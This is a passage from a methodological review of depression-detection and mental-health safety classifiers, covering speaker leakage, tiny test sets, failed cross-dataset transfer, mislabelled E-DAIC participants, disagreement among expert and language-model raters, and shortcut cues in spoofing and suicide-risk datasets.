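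Little also warned that splitting by person could give false confidence, since it won't reveal a confound such as age. Little advised running both splits, treating a large gap between their results as a sign of a confound, and then fixing the confound itself. *GigaScience*'s other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, gave an example of how to check for one. Older people move more in brain scanners, so a team that estimated age from scans tested its model on a subset of people in whom age and movement were uncorrelated.

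In their reply, Saeb and colleagues said that a random split on a small dataset would let a model appear to diagnose Parkinson's from the length of people's noses. They conceded that splitting by person isn't strict enough either, because developers who try many ideas on the same people end up fitting their models to those people. This may be the more serious problem on datasets as heavily used as the DAIC family.

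### What 17 depressed people can show

The official test set of E-DAIC has 56 people. By the official labels, 17 of them are depressed, according to *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, while 21 have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. Suppose that a detector finds 70% of the 17. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

```
1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 17) = 0.22
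```

The true sensitivity could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 92%. The approximation is crude for so few people, but a better method (the Wilson interval) gives a range that is nearly as wide, from 47% to 87% if the detector finds 12 of the 17. The margin shrinks slowly as the number of depressed people grows:

| Depressed people tested | Margin at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 17 (E-DAIC test set, official labels) | 22 points |
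| 21 (E-DAIC test set, by score) | 20 points |
| 86 (all of E-DAIC) | 10 points |
| 323 | 5 points |

At E-DAIC's prevalence, 323 depressed people would mean more than 1,000 interviews.

Comparing two detectors on the same people is somewhat easier, because only the people on whom they disagree matter. But if one detector finds 14 of the 17 depressed people and another finds only 12 of those 14, the two-sided p-value is 0.5. To reach significance at the 5% level, the better detector would have to find six more depressed people than the other without missing any that the other found, a difference of 35 percentage points in sensitivity.

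The official test set also differs from the training data. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (2019) explains that all 56 test interviews used the autonomous version of Ellie. The training and development sets mix autonomous and human-controlled interviews. This is a sensible test for a product that would run without operators, but a low score could mean either that a detector is weak or that it depends on how the operators behaved.

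### Leave-one-subject-out testing

Leave-one-subject-out testing gets more out of a small dataset by testing on everyone in it. Researchers train a model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. Ishikawa and Duke did this for all 275 people in E-DAIC and reached a macro-F1 of 0.723, which they believe is the highest reported under this protocol.

That model combines two inputs. One is text embeddings of the participant's words, which it is trained on. The other is a probability of depression from gpt-oss-120b, a language model that processed the full conversation and was not trained on the dataset.

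| Input | Macro-F1 | AUC | Depressed people found (of 86) | Healthy people flagged (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.621 | 0.647 | 43 | 48 |
| Language model's rating | 0.686 | 0.825 | 58 | 51 |
| Both | 0.723 | 0.768 | 54 | 34 |

Most of the ability to detect depression seems to come from the language model. Adding the trained part raised macro-F1 but lowered the AUC, so the combined model separates the two groups better at its cutoff but ranks people less well. A researcher who cared about AUC would use the language model alone and would need E-DAIC only to set the cutoff. The best cutoff was about 0.15, far below the obvious choice of 0.5.

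Varoquaux advises against leave-one-subject-out testing and prefers to hold out 10% to 20% of the data repeatedly. Varoquaux also objects to pooling the results of the small tests, because the pooled test data are no longer independent of the training data and information can leak between them. In an extreme case, a model learns nothing from E-DAIC except the prevalence of depression. When a depressed person is held out, 85 of the remaining 274 people are depressed, and when a healthy person is held out, 86 are. The model therefore gives every depressed person a slightly lower score than every healthy person, and its pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. This bias makes weak models look worse, so it doesn't explain the good results above.

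The protocol also reserves nobody for a final test. Ishikawa and Duke kept each test person out of training, but anyone who develops a system on E-DAIC this way sees results for all 275 people and can adjust the design to suit them.

### Ninety-six systems and their rankings

Papers on E-DAIC usually compare systems by their scores on the official test set. To test how reliable these rankings are, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 systems from eight combinations of audio, video, text and language-model ratings, two ways of summarising an interview, and six kinds of classifier. They ranked the systems by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set, then again by their scores on the 56 people in it.

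The system that ranked first in cross-validation came twentieth on the official test, and the test winner had ranked forty-first in cross-validation. No system was in the top three of both rankings, and a typical system moved 15 or 16 places between the two rankings.

The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.70, and about three quarters of all pairs of systems came out in the same order both times. Researchers can therefore use the official test to separate good systems from poor ones, but not to find the best of several good systems, which is what most papers use it for.

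Ishikawa and Duke also randomly drew new test sets of 56 people from the official one, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems again each time. The original winner came first in 32% of these samples, and the 95% range for its rank ran from first to nineteenth. The 32% probably overstates how often it would win on new speakers, because every sample came from the same 56 people on whom it had originally won.

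Choosing the best of many systems by their test scores also inflates the winning score. If 96 systems all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors on 56 people, the best score would be about 85%. Real systems share data and make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a laboratory that tries dozens of versions and publishes the best one still benefits from it.

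### Two systems away from home

To find a cue that runs through a whole dataset, researchers need to test on data that someone else collected, because a larger test set from the same dataset would contain the same cue. Two published systems score about 0.95 on their own datasets, with no speaker in both training and test. Ishikawa and Duke ran these systems unchanged on other datasets.

Xia's system uses Chinese interview transcripts from CMDC. The other system, by Daly and Olukoya, uses both the audio and the transcripts of the Italian ANDROIDS interviews, and the table shows its audio component. PDCH is a collection of Chinese psychiatric consultations in which clinicians rated depression on the Hamilton scale, so Ishikawa and Duke tried three cutoffs. They don't say which cutoff they used for the Italian system.

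| System | Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| Chinese text | PDCH, cutoff 8 | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| Chinese text | PDCH, cutoff 17 | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| Chinese text | PDCH, cutoff 24 | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| Chinese text | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| Chinese text | ANDROIDS | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |
| Italian audio | CMDC | 78 | 0.647 | 0.768 |
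| Italian audio | MODMA | 36 | 0.390 | 0.482 |
| Italian audio | PDCH | 62 | 0.472 | 0.625 |
| Italian audio | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.250 | 0.518 |

Many of the very low macro-F1 scores can be explained by a system giving everyone the same label. If c of the n people belong to that class, the macro-F1 is c / (n + c). In E-DAIC, where 86 of 275 people are depressed, labelling everyone depressed gives 86 / (275 + 86) = 0.238, the same score as the Chinese system.

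The PDCH scores fit the same formula, with c equal to 9, 35 and 50. Raising the cutoff moves patients from "depressed" to "healthy", so c must be the number of healthy patients. The Chinese system evidently called all 62 patients healthy, although 53 of them scored at least 8. Its predictions stayed the same, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.127 to 0.446 only because more patients counted as healthy at the higher cutoffs.

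### Bad thresholds and lost ranking ability

A system that gives everyone the same label may still rank people correctly. If a new microphone raises everyone's score by 0.4, nearly everyone may be above the threshold of 0.5. Macro-F1 then collapses, but the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, doesn't change. A clinic could fix this calibration failure by testing a few dozen local patients and moving the threshold, but no threshold can help if the AUC is near 0.5.

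The Chinese text system gave everyone in MODMA the same label, but its AUC was 0.672, so its problem there may be mostly calibration. With only 36 people, though, the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.86 by a standard approximation, so it's also possible that the system can't rank people in MODMA. On PDCH it ranked people no better than chance, so a new threshold wouldn't help.

Changing the cutoff also changes the AUC, because it changes which patients the system has to tell apart. At a cutoff of 8, it has to separate depressed patients from the few who are nearly well. At 24, it has to separate severe depression from everything milder, which is a different task from the one it learned on CMDC.

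Language also complicates these tests. The Chinese system labelled every American in E-DAIC depressed and every Chinese patient in PDCH healthy, so its labels did not track depression. The text half of the Italian system has an AUC of 0.288 on CMDC, well below chance. Its language model was built for Italian, so it can't have extracted the meaning of the Chinese transcripts. It may have relied on something like their length and linked it to depression in the wrong direction. Neither result shows that signs of depression in language fail to transfer, because a fair test would need a model that handles both languages.

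The most encouraging result in the table is the Italian audio system's AUC of 0.768 on CMDC, with an approximate interval of 0.65 to 0.89. The language, country and recording setup were all different, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But a small audio network reached 93% accuracy on CMDC in Cameron and colleagues' study, so the dataset's depressed and healthy speakers are unusually easy to tell apart, for whatever reason. On the much larger E-DAIC, the Italian system performed at chance. Polak and colleagues' classifiers, trained on four merged datasets and tested on a fifth, also did no better than chance. A badly placed threshold can't explain their results, because they are AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

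### Claims of successful transfer

Several papers report better transfer, but their figures need careful reading. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues, 2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 66%, or 74% after feature selection, for models trained on DAIC-WOZ and tested on 50 Swiss German patients with multiple sclerosis. Only four of the 50 patients were depressed, so the share of depressed patients detected could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The paper gives values such as 41% and 76%, which are 7 and 13 out of 17. The DAIC-WOZ test set has 13 depressed people, which together with the four patients makes 17, so the reported scores evidently combine the new patients with people from the original dataset.

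Combining the datasets also lets a classifier use each person's dataset as a cue. Flagging everyone from DAIC-WOZ and nobody from the Swiss group would find 13 of the 17 depressed people and clear 46 of the 77 others, a balanced accuracy of 68%. The researchers scaled the measurements separately for each dataset, which should make this cue harder to use. Still, only a separate score for the Swiss patients could show transfer, and it would be very uncertain because just four of them were depressed.

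Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026) took much more care over leakage in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, and found that leakage alone could raise F1 on MODMA from 0.63 to 0.86. They trained a network to place depressed English speakers and depressed Mandarin speakers close together. In leave-one-speaker-out testing on all 52 MODMA speakers, the network reached an F1 of 0.640 for the depressed class, versus 0.622 without this cross-lingual training. But 23 of the 52 speakers are depressed, so labelling everyone as depressed would score 0.61.

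When Pattanayak and colleagues trained their two linear classifiers on English alone, both labelled all ten Mandarin test speakers healthy. A network trained on both languages ranked speech segments well (AUC of about 0.8) but identified only one or two of the five depressed speakers. The researchers attributed this to poor calibration, though ten speakers are too few to establish even that.

*Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that models trained on English datasets generalise strongly, with weighted F1 scores mostly above 70% to 80%. Two of the three datasets it names, ADReSS and Pitt, are for dementia, and ADReSS consists of recordings from Pitt, so testing across those two barely changes the corpus. A weak model can also get a high weighted F1 when few people in a dataset are depressed. For example, a program that flags nobody scores 0.73 on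 EATD.

Facial measurements avoid the language problem. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* describes models trained on participants in a German clinical trial and tested on E-DAIC. Their estimates of the exact depression score were nearly useless, but one version separated depressed from healthy people with an AUC of 0.70. We would expect this pattern if ranking transfers better than calibration, although the 0.70 is a selected result from several versions.

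### A null result from specialty clinics

Sha and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence that depression can be detected from audio. Besides their leakage experiment, they tested several kinds of model on Bridge2AI data from about 770 people who had completed the PHQ-9, roughly 100 of whom were depressed. No speaker was in both the training and test sets, and they repeated each test with 20 or 50 random splits. Average Youden's J was 0.08 for logistic regression, 0.02 for a support vector machine, 0.01 for a random forest and zero for a neural network that processed the sound over time.

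The dataset is larger than most in this field and the testing was careful, so the result should be taken seriously. It rules out an easily heard difference that shows up everywhere. But the participants came from specialty clinics, and the project had selected them for known disorders, including neurological and vocal ones. Many of the "healthy" people therefore had conditions that can make a voice slow, flat or hoarse even without depression. Neurological illness can also cause the tiredness, poor sleep and poor concentration that the PHQ-9 counts as symptoms of depression, which makes the depression label less reliable.

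The inputs were also limited. The simpler classifiers received 11 summary measurements, such as speaking rate and variation in pitch. The reported results come from recordings of everyone reading the same passage aloud, which removes differences in what people say and much of the variation in how they say it. Sha and colleagues say a story-retelling task gave essentially the same results. They had no access to the raw audio, so they couldn't use embeddings from pretrained speech networks. In Dumpala and colleagues' study of new speakers, standard acoustic measurements gave a J of 0.08 to 0.12, and speaker embeddings gave 0.14 to 0.26. The Bridge2AI results are about what one would expect from the weaker inputs.

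Sha and colleagues also describe correlations between the measurements and depression as close to zero, but with so few depressed people even a useful measurement would have a small correlation. The largest was −0.08, for speaking rate. For a yes-or-no label with prevalence p, a rank correlation r corresponds to an AUC of:

```
0.5 + |r| / √(12 × p × (1 − p))  =  0.5 + 0.08 / √(12 × 0.13 × 0.87)  =  0.57
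```

If we pick one depressed and one non-depressed person at random, the depressed person speaks more slowly about 57% of the time. This correlation is too weak to be useful for diagnosis, and it may be partly due to chance because it is the largest of 11. But its direction matches what clinicians have long described.

### From Aachen to Oldenburg

A better test of whether the voice carries a signal uses the same language and task at two psychiatric hospitals. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with 44 patients and 52 healthy people in Aachen and 20 patients and 19 healthy people in Oldenburg. Clinicians had diagnosed the patients. In a quiet room, each participant told a tablet a positive and a negative story from their own life, and the researchers extracted more than 80 measurements of voice and language.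 In an earlier study within Aachen, a speech model had reached an AUC of 0.93.

The researchers selected the features and trained the models on the Aachen data alone, then tested them on Oldenburg.

| Inputs | AUC in Oldenburg | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.633 | 0.519 to 0.750 |
| Age, sex and education | 0.672 | 0.500 to 0.843 |
| Speech, corrected for age and education | 0.588 | 0.433 to 0.742 |
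| Depression questionnaire | 0.820 | 0.668 to 0.940 |
| Questionnaire and speech | 0.825 | 0.667 to 0.954 |

Speech did no better than three basic facts about each person, and it added almost nothing to the questionnaire. After correction for age and education, the interval for speech includes 0.5. Each row shows the best of five kinds of classifier, apparently chosen by its Oldenburg result, so the figures may be slightly high. But the Oldenburg patients were much less depressed on average than those in Aachen, which would make their depression harder to detect.

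The speech model flagged 32 of the 39 people, including 13 of the 19 who were healthy. Differences in shimmer between the two hospitals may explain why. In Aachen, one shimmer measure from the negative stories averaged 5.5 for healthy people and 6.8 for patients. In Oldenburg, it averaged 7.6 for healthy people and 6.5 for patients, so a threshold that separated the groups in Aachen would flag most healthy people in Oldenburg. Menne and colleagues attribute the problem to the recordings, since the hospitals used different tablets and didn't fix the distance to the microphone. Age may also have contributed, because the healthy people in Oldenburg were 16 years older on average.

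The researchers consider timing and the broad shape of the spectrum to be more robust, but their own results only partly support this. The main spectral measure, MFCC1, was much higher for patients than for healthy people in Aachen (102 compared with 85) but slightly lower in Oldenburg (102 compared with 105). Across both sites, patients made far more pauses in the negative stories, but their stories were also much longer (81 seconds compared with 31). Pauses took up 58% of the patients' recordings and 56% of the healthy people's. Words per second, calculated from the averages, were only 7% lower for patients.

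The biggest difference was in how long people talked, which may depend on the situation as much as on the illness. Patients in treatment may be used to telling such stories. In ANDROIDS, the depressed participants spoke for less time than the healthy ones.

### The average of 105 studies

These disappointing results are usually contrasted with the much higher accuracy of the field as a whole, which partly reflects how many models and features each team tried. In Maran and colleagues' meta-analysis, the studies' best results average 81% accuracy and their worst average 66%, so the choice of model and features within a study accounts for a difference of about 15 percentage points.

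The studies' best accuracies range from 29% to 99%, and about 97% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so their average doesn't describe how any particular detector would perform. Maran and colleagues rated 50 of the 105 studies as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

Maran and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between validation methods, but their categories don't separate studies with speaker leakage from those without it. They grouped studies by whether they used a single held-out set, several folds or leave-one-out testing, and any of these can put the same speaker in both the training and test sets. They also note the lack of large studies of whether detectors generalise across countries and settings.

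### What kind of signal is still plausible

The best-supported signal of depression is what people say. A language model with no training on E-DAIC ranked its participants with an AUC of 0.825, and another did nearly as well on primary care visits in Chen and colleagues' study, with an AUC of 0.774. Neither model was trained on the dataset it was tested on, so neither could have learned that dataset's microphones or speakers. Both were also given the interviewer's or doctor's words, and much of what they detect is probably people describing their symptoms. A short questionnaire gets the same information more directly, so the models are most useful for conversations that are taking place anyway.

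The sound of the voice plausibly carries a small signal of depression. Results on new speakers and new sites mostly fall between chance and an AUC of about 0.65, though the Italian system reached 0.768 on CMDC. If the Aachen model screened 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, and performed as it did in Oldenburg, it would find 95 of the depressed people but also flag 616 healthy ones. Only 13% of those flagged would be depressed, compared with 10% of everyone screened.

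The voice may be more informative about changes in one person than about differences between people. In Gerczuk and colleagues' study, predictions from speech alone had a correlation of about 0.3 with each person's mood over time. That correlation is also modest, and the study covered only two weeks.

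## Labels that rest on human judgement

Labels are sometimes wrong, but the scores in the previous sections count every disagreement between a detector and a label as the detector's mistake. A questionnaire, a clinician's rating and a formal diagnosis can put the same person in different classes. Experts who grade chatbot replies for safety also disagree with one another.

### How well rating scales match a diagnosis

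In *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder*, Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024) compared three common rating scales with a structured diagnostic interview. They recruited 267 people being treated for depression at German hospitals and followed them for up to a year. They recorded 550 telephone interviews, and in 154 of these the person met the criteria for depression at the time.

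The researchers also trained a classifier on the sound of the patients' voices and tested it on new speakers. The last column of the table is calculated from their published counts.

| Method | Depressed cases found (of 154) | Other cases flagged (of 396) | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, filled in by the patient | 102 | 81 | 73% | 76% |
| Hamilton scale, rated by a clinician | 128 | 149 | 73% | 68% |
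| QIDS-C, rated by a clinician | 134 | 154 | 74% | 68% |
| Speech classifier | 109 | 152 | 66% | 64% |

Bauer and colleagues' main figures of 73% for two of the scales and 66% for speech are balanced accuracies, not the share of cases in which each method matched the diagnosis. By plain accuracy, only the PHQ-9 beat a program that always answers "not depressed", which would be right in 72% of cases. Adding speech to the answers on the scales raised balanced accuracy by at most one percentage point.

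These patients were hard to classify by any method, because all had recently been depressed and many who no longer met the criteria still had symptoms. The scales would probably match the diagnosis better in a sample that included people who had never been depressed.

The same counts show that questionnaire labels can make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector gave the correct diagnosis in all 550 cases. Tested against the PHQ-9, it would seem to find only 102 of the 183 cases labelled depressed (56%) and to clear 315 of the 367 labelled healthy (86%), for a Youden's J of 0.42. Ishikawa and Duke's best model reached 0.45 against the PHQ-8 labels in E-DAIC. The two samples are too different to compare directly, but a detector can evidently do well on such labels by predicting how people fill in a questionnaire, which isn't quite the same as detecting depression.

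### Self-reports and clinicians' ratings

Clinicians' ratings also differ from patients' self-reports. Hajduska-Dér, Kiss and colleagues (2022), in *The applicability of the Beck Depression Inventory and Hamilton Depression Scale*, cite earlier research that puts the correlation between the two scales at 0.4 to 0.7 before treatment. Patients fill in the Beck inventory, which emphasises how they feel, while clinicians complete the Hamilton scale, which gives more weight to physical symptoms and behaviour.

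Hajduska-Dér and colleagues trained a model to estimate Beck scores from the speech of 218 Hungarians, 43 of whom also had a Hamilton score from a clinician. For those 43, the model's average error was 8.7 points against the Beck score and 7.1 against the Hamilton score, converted to the same scale. They conclude that the model's estimates are closer to the clinician's rating, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.129).

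A simpler explanation is that a weak model tends to guess near the average score of the people it was trained on, which was 16. The 43 people were mostly depressed and averaged about 26 points on the Beck inventory and 21 on the converted Hamilton scale, so guesses near 16 would tend to be closer to the Hamilton scores. The model's correlations with the two scores were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.21, so there is little sign that it tracked the clinician's judgement better.

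A clinician's rating still needs a cutoff to become a yes-or-no label. In the Chinese consultations that Ishikawa and Duke used, moving the cutoff on the Hamilton depression scale from 8 to 24 changes the labels of 41 of the 62 patients.

### What people mean by their answers

The PHQ-8 asks how often symptoms have "bothered" people, but its answer options, such as "nearly every day", describe frequency. *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions* (Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues, 2025) asked people to imagine that they overslept nearly every day and didn't mind. Taken literally, the instructions call for a score of 0, but only 54.7% of 503 people from the general population and 15.5% of a clinical sample chose it. Three quarters of the clinical sample chose the maximum score, 3.

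A three-point difference on one question is enough to move anyone who scores between 7 and 12 across the cutoff of 10. In E-DAIC, 110 of the 275 people score between 5 and 14, so many are close to the cutoff. But Panayiotou and colleagues found that people's total scores didn't depend on how they had read the instructions, so the confusion probably adds noise to the labels without shifting them all in one direction.

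People may also answer carelessly or hold something back. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model compared users' conversations with their PHQ-9 scores. The audit found direct evidence against the score in 10.1% of transcripts, and in 33.3% of those from people whose scores indicated minimal symptoms. Separately, 7.1% of users gave the same answer to every question. The language model may have misjudged some transcripts, but the pattern suggests that many of the wrong scores are too low.

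*Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* comes closest to such an audit for DAIC-WOZ. Its annotators revised each symptom score using evidence from the interview. The revised totals would move only six of the 189 people across the cutoff. But the annotators used the original questionnaire answers as a reference, so they were unlikely to depart from those answers often.

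### Twenty wrong labels in E-DAIC

E-DAIC labels 20 people "not depressed" even though they score 10 or more. This is a different kind of fault, which has nothing to do with psychiatry. *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (Ali, Fouda and colleagues, 2024) lists their participant numbers, which help to trace the errors.

According to the official manual, USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the interviews numbered 300 to 492 are the original DAIC-WOZ interviews, in which a person controlled Ellie. Fifteen of the 20 errors are in that range, but Lin found only one such mismatch in the labels that came with DAIC-WOZ.

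| People | Score of 10 or more | "Depressed" in DAIC-WOZ labels | "Depressed" in E-DAIC labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 original participants | 57 | 56 | 42 |
| 86 added participants | 29 | – | 24 |
| All 275 | 86 | – | 66 |

Fourteen people are apparently labelled depressed in DAIC-WOZ but healthy in E-DAIC, from the same interview. The labelling errors most likely arose when the university prepared the E-DAIC label files.

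The reason for the 20 errors is unclear, since the manual lists both the score and the yes-or-no label without explaining how the label follows from the score. Typing mistakes are an unlikely cause, because all the errors go in the same direction. If such mistakes were equally likely for everyone, the chance of this happening would be less than one in a billion. A stricter rule for some participants, such as a higher cutoff, would fit better. Anyone with access to the data could start by checking whether the 20 people have the lowest scores in the depressed group.

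Researchers have handled the labelling errors differently. Watawana and colleagues corrected them. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* states the rule of 10 or more but keeps the uncorrected count. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) lists the 20 errors but swaps the totals, giving 189 depressed people and 86 healthy ones. In DAIC-WOZ, the only mismatch is participant 409. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (Kang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) excludes that participant and nine others with faulty recordings or transcripts.

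Correcting the labels lowers the accuracy of a program that always answers "not depressed" from 76% to 69%. A detector that applied the cutoff perfectly would be only 93% accurate on the official labels, with an F1 of 0.87 for the depressed class. Papers on E-DAIC should state how many people they count as depressed, since a difference of a few points between two systems could come from the labels alone.

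### Random errors lower the score

Suppose that a detector is right about 90% of people, and that 15% of the test labels are wrong at random. The detector will agree with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

```
both right:          0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765
both wrong:          0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015
apparent accuracy:                 0.78
```

Even a perfect detector would appear to be only 85% accurate. The label errors also make detectors harder to compare. A detector that is right 80% of the time would appear to be 71% accurate, and one that is right 90% of the time would appear to be 78% accurate, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to seven. On a test set of 56 people, the gap would be about four people instead of six.

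If e is the share of wrong labels, the true accuracy can be recovered from the apparent one:

```
true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)
```

This correction works for published results only if the detector and the label make their mistakes independently. In the example, the detector appears to be 78% accurate when the mistakes are independent. If all its mistakes were about people who also had wrong labels, it would agree with the labels 95% of the time and so appear to be 95% accurate.

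A detector that works from transcripts and a label based on self-report are likely to be wrong about the same people. Someone who hides their symptoms on the questionnaire may well hide them from Ellie a few minutes later. The label and the detector's output will then both be "not depressed", and the detector will be scored as correct.

### Errors that follow a group, site or rater

Label errors can also create a shortcut. Imagine two clinics that each assess 100 patients, with the same true share of depressed people. A lenient clinician at the first labels 50 patients depressed, and a strict one at the second labels only 10. A classifier that could recognise the clinic from the sound of the room, and nothing else, would have an AUC of 0.74:

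```
all pairs:                                    60 × 140           = 8,400
depressed at clinic 1, healthy at clinic 2:   50 × 90            = 4,500   right
same clinic:                                  50 × 50 + 10 × 90  = 3,400   tie
AUC = (4,500 + 3,400 / 2) / 8,400 = 0.74
```

The arithmetic is the same as for merged corpora, except that the clinics' patients don't differ. Scoring each clinic separately would reveal the problem, but no split that leaves both clinics in the training and test data would.

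Psychiatric clinicians have long differed in this way. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed on diagnoses after watching the same videotaped interviews. If researchers merged diagnoses from two countries with different diagnostic habits, a speaker's accent alone could partly predict the label.

Labels assigned by software can also be systematically biased. Lin used 880 combinations of language model, instructions and scoring method to rate the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Among people below the questionnaire's cutoff, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were flagged more often than their depression scores predicted. Across the whole sample, people who talked more were also flagged more often than their scores predicted. Using these ratings as labels would make talkativeness a cue for depression, and a detector that counted words would then score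 better in testing as well as in training.

### When experts grade chatbot replies

Safety classifiers have the same problems when their labels come from people's judgements. According to Stanford University (2026), developers of leading chatbots employ psychologists and psychiatrists to rate the safety of replies to mental health questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. Disagreement about which replies fall short would make such a figure less reliable.

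Experts may agree very little. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three certified psychiatrists independently graded language models' replies using the same instructions and scoring guide. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.087 and 0.295. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between the raters or inconsistency. The psychiatrists disagreed most on the items that mattered most for safety, including suicide and self-harm.

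An intraclass correlation can be low even when raters usually give similar grades, if nearly all the replies are about equally good. Agreement can also be much better, as in another evaluation where licensed clinicians from one company rated simulated conversations about suicide risk with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. That figure isn't directly comparable with an intraclass correlation, and sharing an employer may have helped the clinicians agree. But their scoring guide focused on specific safe and unsafe behaviours, which are probably easier to agree on than overall quality.

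Averaging several experts' grades helps if their disagreements are random. With a correlation of r between single raters, the average of n raters has a reliability of:

```
n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

If the psychiatrists' figures describe single ratings, the average of all three would have a reliability of 0.22 to 0.56. Reaching 0.75 would take eight psychiatrists if the upper figure is right and 32 if the lower one is. But experts may disagree because they hold different views of good care. One might want a chatbot to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and another might want it to refer the user to a crisis line at once. An average grade would then reflect neither view. According to Stanford University's account, the researchers want developers to use such disagreement in training, which requires keeping each expert's grade.

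### Replacing the experts with a language model

A language model can grade far more replies than psychiatrists can, but Lin's results suggest that language models disagree with each other too. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in depression scores, while stable differences between the participants explained 10.5%. Pairs of raters that each ranked people reasonably well (an AUC of at least 0.70) gave opposite decisions for an average of 40% of participants. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

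Much of this disagreement came from differences in how many people each rater flagged. When Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's threshold, disagreement fell from 40% to 20% and average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. The raters were open models with at most 21 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

But consistent ratings could still be wrong. When the better raters all had to flag the same number of people, they disagreed with one another on 18% of participants and with the questionnaire on 24%. They sometimes disagreed with the questionnaire on the same participants, so agreement between two language models is weak evidence that a label is correct.

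### Holding out the rater

A safety classifier can learn a rater's habits if raters differ in strictness and the text contains clues to who labelled it. This can easily happen when each rater labels a separate batch. If a strict rater labels all the messages from a teenagers' forum and a lenient one labels messages from a workplace chatbot, the classifier can learn to treat teenage slang as a sign of danger.

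If messages are assigned to raters at random, a classifier can't use the text to predict which rater labelled a message. Differences in strictness between raters then act like random error, which makes the classifier appear less accurate than it is but doesn't give it a shortcut. Having several raters label some of the same messages also lets developers measure how much the raters differ.

If the labels already exist, developers can hold out whole raters. They train the classifier on messages that some raters labelled and test it on different messages that only the other raters labelled. For comparison, they train it on the same number of messages from all the raters. An ordinary random split can't reveal this shortcut, because the same raters' habits appear in both the training and test data. With three raters, only three such tests are possible, so one unusual rater can dominate the result.

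A classifier may score lower on messages labelled by a held-out rater because it learned features specific to the other raters' batches, or because the held-out rater has different standards, which would lower even a good classifier's score. Developers can distinguish the two by asking the original raters to relabel the held-out rater's messages. If the score recovers, the classifier had learned the original raters' shared standard and can apply it to new material. If it stays low, the classifier probably depended on something specific to its training batches.

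## Shortcuts found in safety classifiers

Shortcuts can arise even when every label is correct. The makers of a synthetic-speech dataset know which clips are fake, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgment. But *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann et al., 2021) found that genuine and fake clips tended to differ in the length of their silences in ASVspoof, the benchmark for a public competition in detecting fake voices.

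The researchers trained models only on the length of the silence at the start of each clip. The best model had an equal error rate of 15.1%, meaning that at one threshold it missed 15.1% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the genuine clips. RawNet2, a neural network, had an equal error rate of 3.6% on the original clips and 15.5% when the researchers trimmed the silence, so without the silence it did about as well as the model that used only silence length. Trimming may also have removed useful traces of the speech generator, so the length of the silence may not explain the whole rise. All the clips came from one benchmark, and silence length was linked to whether a clip was fake in both its training and test data, so testing within the benchmark could not reveal that a model relied on this shortcut.

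### Suicide-risk classifiers and the forum a post came from

Datasets for detecting suicide risk often take their labels from the source of the text. Researchers label all posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts, as "suicidal" and take the other class from other forums. *CautionSuicide* (2024) describes a classifier intended for chatbot conversations and a dataset of about 233,000 posts labelled this way, half of which were used for training. The non-suicidal posts came from r/teenagers, and the classifier was 94.3% accurate on test posts. It could have reached that accuracy by distinguishing posts on a support forum from teenagers' everyday conversation.

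*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2024) uses a wider range of non-suicidal forums, including r/socialanxiety and r/geopolitics. Researchers could hold out any of those forums as a test, but not r/SuicideWatch, because it supplied all 18,566 suicidal posts. No split can separate "suicidal" from "posted on r/SuicideWatch" when the two always coincide. Hasan et al. (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, collected posts from the same forums over the same three months, but had two people label each of the 37,821 posts by its content. Researchers could use any suicidal posts from r/bipolar, or non-suicidal posts from r/SuicideWatch, to test whether a classifier relies on the forum.

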